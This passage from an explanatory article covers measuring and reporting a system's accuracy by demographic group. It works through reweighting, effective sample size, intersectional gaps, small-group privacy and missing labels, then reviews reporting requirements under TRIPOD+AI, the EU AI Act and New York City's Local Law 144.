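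Collecting all cases under the same conditions makes groups easier to compare, but it can hide failures that occur under other conditions. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so testing only in good lighting would understate the gap between groups.

### Reweighting and the effective sample size

With equal sampling, group C supplies a third of the test cases but only 2% of the population. The evaluator therefore has to reweight the cases before estimating the overall score. If $v_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $w_g$ its share of the test set, each of its cases gets the weight

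$$a_i = \frac{v_g}{w_g}$$

Each case from group A counts as 2.7 cases, each from B as 0.24 and each from C as 0.06. The weighted average of the marks is the score standardised to the population's mix.

Unequal weights make the overall score less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

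$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_g v_g^2/n_g}$$

For equal sampling, this is

$$\frac{2000}{3\,(0.9^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.02^2)} \approx 816$$

The 2,000 cases estimate the overall score only as precisely as a simple random sample of 816 would. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/816}$, or 1.4 points, which gives the interval of ±2.7 in the table. Most of the loss of precision comes from group A, which has 90% of the population but only a third of the cases. The effective sample size is about 1,445 for the compromise and the full 2,000 for proportional sampling.

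The formula uses only the weights, so an evaluator can compare designs before testing any system. It is exact in this example because accuracy is the same in every group. When accuracy differs, the standard error of the overall score comes from the groups' own standard errors:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g v_g^2\, \text{SE}_g^2}$$

The effective sample size applies only to the overall score. Group C's score is still based on all 666 of its cases, because they all have the same weight.

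### A completed table

Suppose the evaluator chooses the compromise design and tests a system that gets 1,104 cases right in group A, 340 in group B and 280 in group C.

| Group or average | Cases | Population share | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 90% | 92.0% | 90.3% to 93.4% |
| Group B | 400 | 8% | 85.0% | 81.2% to 88.2% |
| Group C | 400 | 2% | 70.0% | 65.3% to 74.3% |
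| **Pooled score** (weights 60%, 20%, 20%) | 2,000 | | 86.2% | 84.7% to 87.7% |
| **Standardised score** (weights 90%, 8%, 2%) | 2,000 | | 91.0% | 89.6% to 92.4% |
| **Unweighted group average** (a third each) | 2,000 | | 82.3% | 80.4% to 84.3% |
| **Worst-group score** (group C) | 400 | | 70.0% | 65.3% to 74.3% |

The group rows use Wilson intervals. The three averages use the standard error formula above, with each average's own weights in place of $v_g$.

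The best headline for this system is "91% overall, 70% in the worst group". The pooled score of 86.2% reflects a mix of groups that the evaluator chose for precision, so it doesn't estimate accuracy for any real population. It still belongs in the table because readers can check it against the raw results. Readers whose population has a different mix can reweight the three group scores.

A note below the table should give the system's version, the metric, the source of the population shares and how the evaluator recorded group membership. If some people contributed several cases, the note should also give the number of people, since cases from the same person aren't independent.

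Error rates can make the differences clearer. Barocas and colleagues quote a NIST warning that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. A drop from 99% to 98% looks small, although it doubles the number of people with a wrong result. In the table above, the error rates are 8%, 15% and 30%, so errors are nearly four times as common in group C as in group A.

### Overlapping groups

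A person can belong to several groups at once, defined by attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity. The simplest way to report these groups is to give each attribute its own block of rows in the table. Each person then belongs to exactly one group per block, so averaging a block's group scores, weighted by each group's share of the test set, must give the same pooled score for every block. If it doesn't, the table contains a mistake or some people are missing from a block.

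An average over all the rows would count each person once per attribute, so each unweighted average should cover the rows for only one attribute. If people can select more than one ethnicity, the evaluator can either treat each combination as its own group or keep the overlapping rows in the table and leave them out of the averages.

Separate blocks can hide a failure in a combination of groups. Suppose a test has equal numbers of people in these four groups:

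| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Women | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| **Both sexes** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy differs by 20 points between younger and older men, but reporting results by sex alone or by age alone would show no gap. Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each attribute and for combinations of attributes.

### Very small groups and privacy

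Combining attributes soon produces groups with only a few people. For such a group, a count like "7 of 9" is clearer than a percentage because it shows how little data there is. The Wilson interval for 7 of 9 runs from 45% to 94%. The evaluator can set a minimum group size for the worst-group score before the test so that a handful of cases doesn't determine it, but groups below the minimum should stay in the table. The evaluator can also report a shrunken estimate beside the raw result, labeled as such.

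Merging small groups into "Other" can hide a failure in one of them, so an evaluator who does this should at least list the merged groups and their sizes.

Small groups also create a privacy problem. If a table on a medical test shows that one of the two patients in a group has the disease, each patient can work out the other's diagnosis from their own.

Leaving out the row may not hide its figures, because readers can subtract the other rows from the total. If the completed table above omitted group C, a reader could still calculate its size as $2000 - 1200 - 400 = 400$ and its number of correct answers as $1724 - 1104 - 340 = 280$. To prevent this, the evaluator can hide a second row, merge groups, publish less exact totals, or give the full table confidentially to a regulator or independent reviewer.

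### Missing group labels

Some people don't state their ethnicity, and many datasets don't include it. People whose group is unknown need their own row, showing how many there are and the system's score for them. Dropping them can distort the results if the system works unusually well or badly for them.

The unknown cases also determine how low or high a group's score could be. Suppose the test above included another 100 people whose group is unknown, and the system was right for 60 of them. If only the 40 people with wrong results belong to group C, the group's accuracy falls from 70% to $280/440$, or 63.6%. If only the 60 people with right results belong to it, its accuracy rises to $340/460$, or 73.9%. This range reflects only the missing labels and doesn't include sampling uncertainty.

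Evaluators who can't ask people which group they belong to may infer it from names or photographs. Barocas and colleagues object that inferred labels can be wrong and that imposing a label on someone also raises ethical problems.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have true accuracies of 90% and 60%, and a random 20% of the people in each end up in the other group. The measured accuracies are

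$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84\% \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 90 = 66\%$$

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. Real labelling mistakes are often far from random. In Pipal and colleagues' test, the name-based software WRU failed to identify most Black voters as Black, so an audit that relied on it would count them in other groups' scores.

#### Weighting by predicted group

Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, propose a method for test sets without group labels. It applies to classifiers with two classes of unequal size, such as a small class of sick patients and a large class of healthy ones. The groups are kinds of case within a class, such as subtypes of a disease, which they call subconcepts. The training data must include subconcept labels, but the test data need not.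 The method has four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to predict the subconcept of each case.
2. Give each subconcept in the smaller class a weight inversely proportional to its size in the training data. Every subconcept in the larger class gets a weight of 1.
3. For each test case, average these weights according to the predicted probabilities. A case that is equally likely to be a common or a rare subtype gets a weight halfway between the two.
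4. Calculate balanced accuracy, counting each case by its weight.

In one illustration, a classifier detects 95% of cases of a common subtype, which makes up 90% of the sick patients, but only 10% of cases of a rare subtype. Recall is 86.5% across all sick patients, but 52.5% when the two subtypes are weighted equally.

Maxson and colleagues measured how closely the full test score followed the scores on the largest and smallest subconcepts across a collection of benchmark datasets. Ordinary balanced accuracy correlated at 0.985 with the score on the largest subconcept and 0.789 with the score on the smallest, a difference of 0.196. Weighting by predicted subconcept cut the difference to 0.129, and weighting by the true labels cut it to 0.047. Predicted subconcepts therefore provided a little under half the correction that true labels did. The method did not consistently improve AUC.

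The weights were more accurate when the second classifier was better at recognising subconcepts. Rare cases that look like common ones will get too low a weight, and the main classifier may be especially likely to get them wrong. The method could then understate the errors on rare cases that it is meant to reveal.

The weighted score can also be higher than the ordinary one, because rare subconcepts are sometimes easy. Maxson and colleagues suggest investigating further when the two scores differ greatly in either direction. The method produces only one overall score, so finding the subconcept with the problem still requires group labels on at least some test cases.

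### What guidance and laws require

Barocas and colleagues recommend documenting every choice behind an evaluation, including its goal, groups, data, metrics and analysis. They suggest model cards as one place to do this. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses and performance, including results by group. Model cards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a developer can leave out a bad result.

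#### Medical research

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. The checklist covers reporting performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", and describing known health inequalities, differences between demographic groups in the data, and whether researchers measured outcomes in the same way for every group.

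The checklist lets researchers decide which subgroups are key. Its separate list for abstracts includes performance estimates with intervals but doesn't mention subgroups. A paper can follow the guidance and still report only a pooled score in its abstract, the part that most people read.

Developers can also choose which metric to report for each group. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies and identified gaps in how the field handles uncertainty and combinations of attributes. If two developers report group results using different metrics, readers could be unable to compare their models.

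#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for such a system must state its overall accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the technical documentation that developers prepare for the authorities to include both the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups.

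Neither provision sets a minimum sample size or requires confidence intervals. Developers can also argue that group results are not appropriate for their system. Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but they are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers quality management.

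These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The amendment's new Article 4a also addresses missing labels by allowing developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Developers of systems that aren't high-risk may use the exception under similar conditions, but the article doesn't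 oblige them to look for bias.

#### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose between candidates. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for their combinations. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 20% of white applicants, the highest rate, and 10% of Asian applicants, the ratio for the latter is 0.5. The audit doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people.

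New York City's rules (hosted by American Legal Publishing) let the auditor omit a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the audit data. According to National Law Review, the published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. Readers can then calculate the missing ratio themselves. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists this exclusion among the changes made after public comments, along with a requirement to publish the number of people whose category is unknown.

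A cutoff based on a category's share of applicants is a poor way to screen out noisy results. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 950 people, which is enough for a fairly precise selection rate. In an audit of 200, the auditor would have to keep a category of only six. A minimum number of people would work better, and the auditor could publish the results of smaller categories as counts.

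#### How often developers report group results

Reporting by group is still rare for medical AI in the US. In the review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of approved devices came with information on race or ethnicity, so fewer than 4% could have published accuracy for each racial group. For most of these devices, a hospital therefore can't standardise the developer's score to its own patients or find out which group the device is least accurate for.
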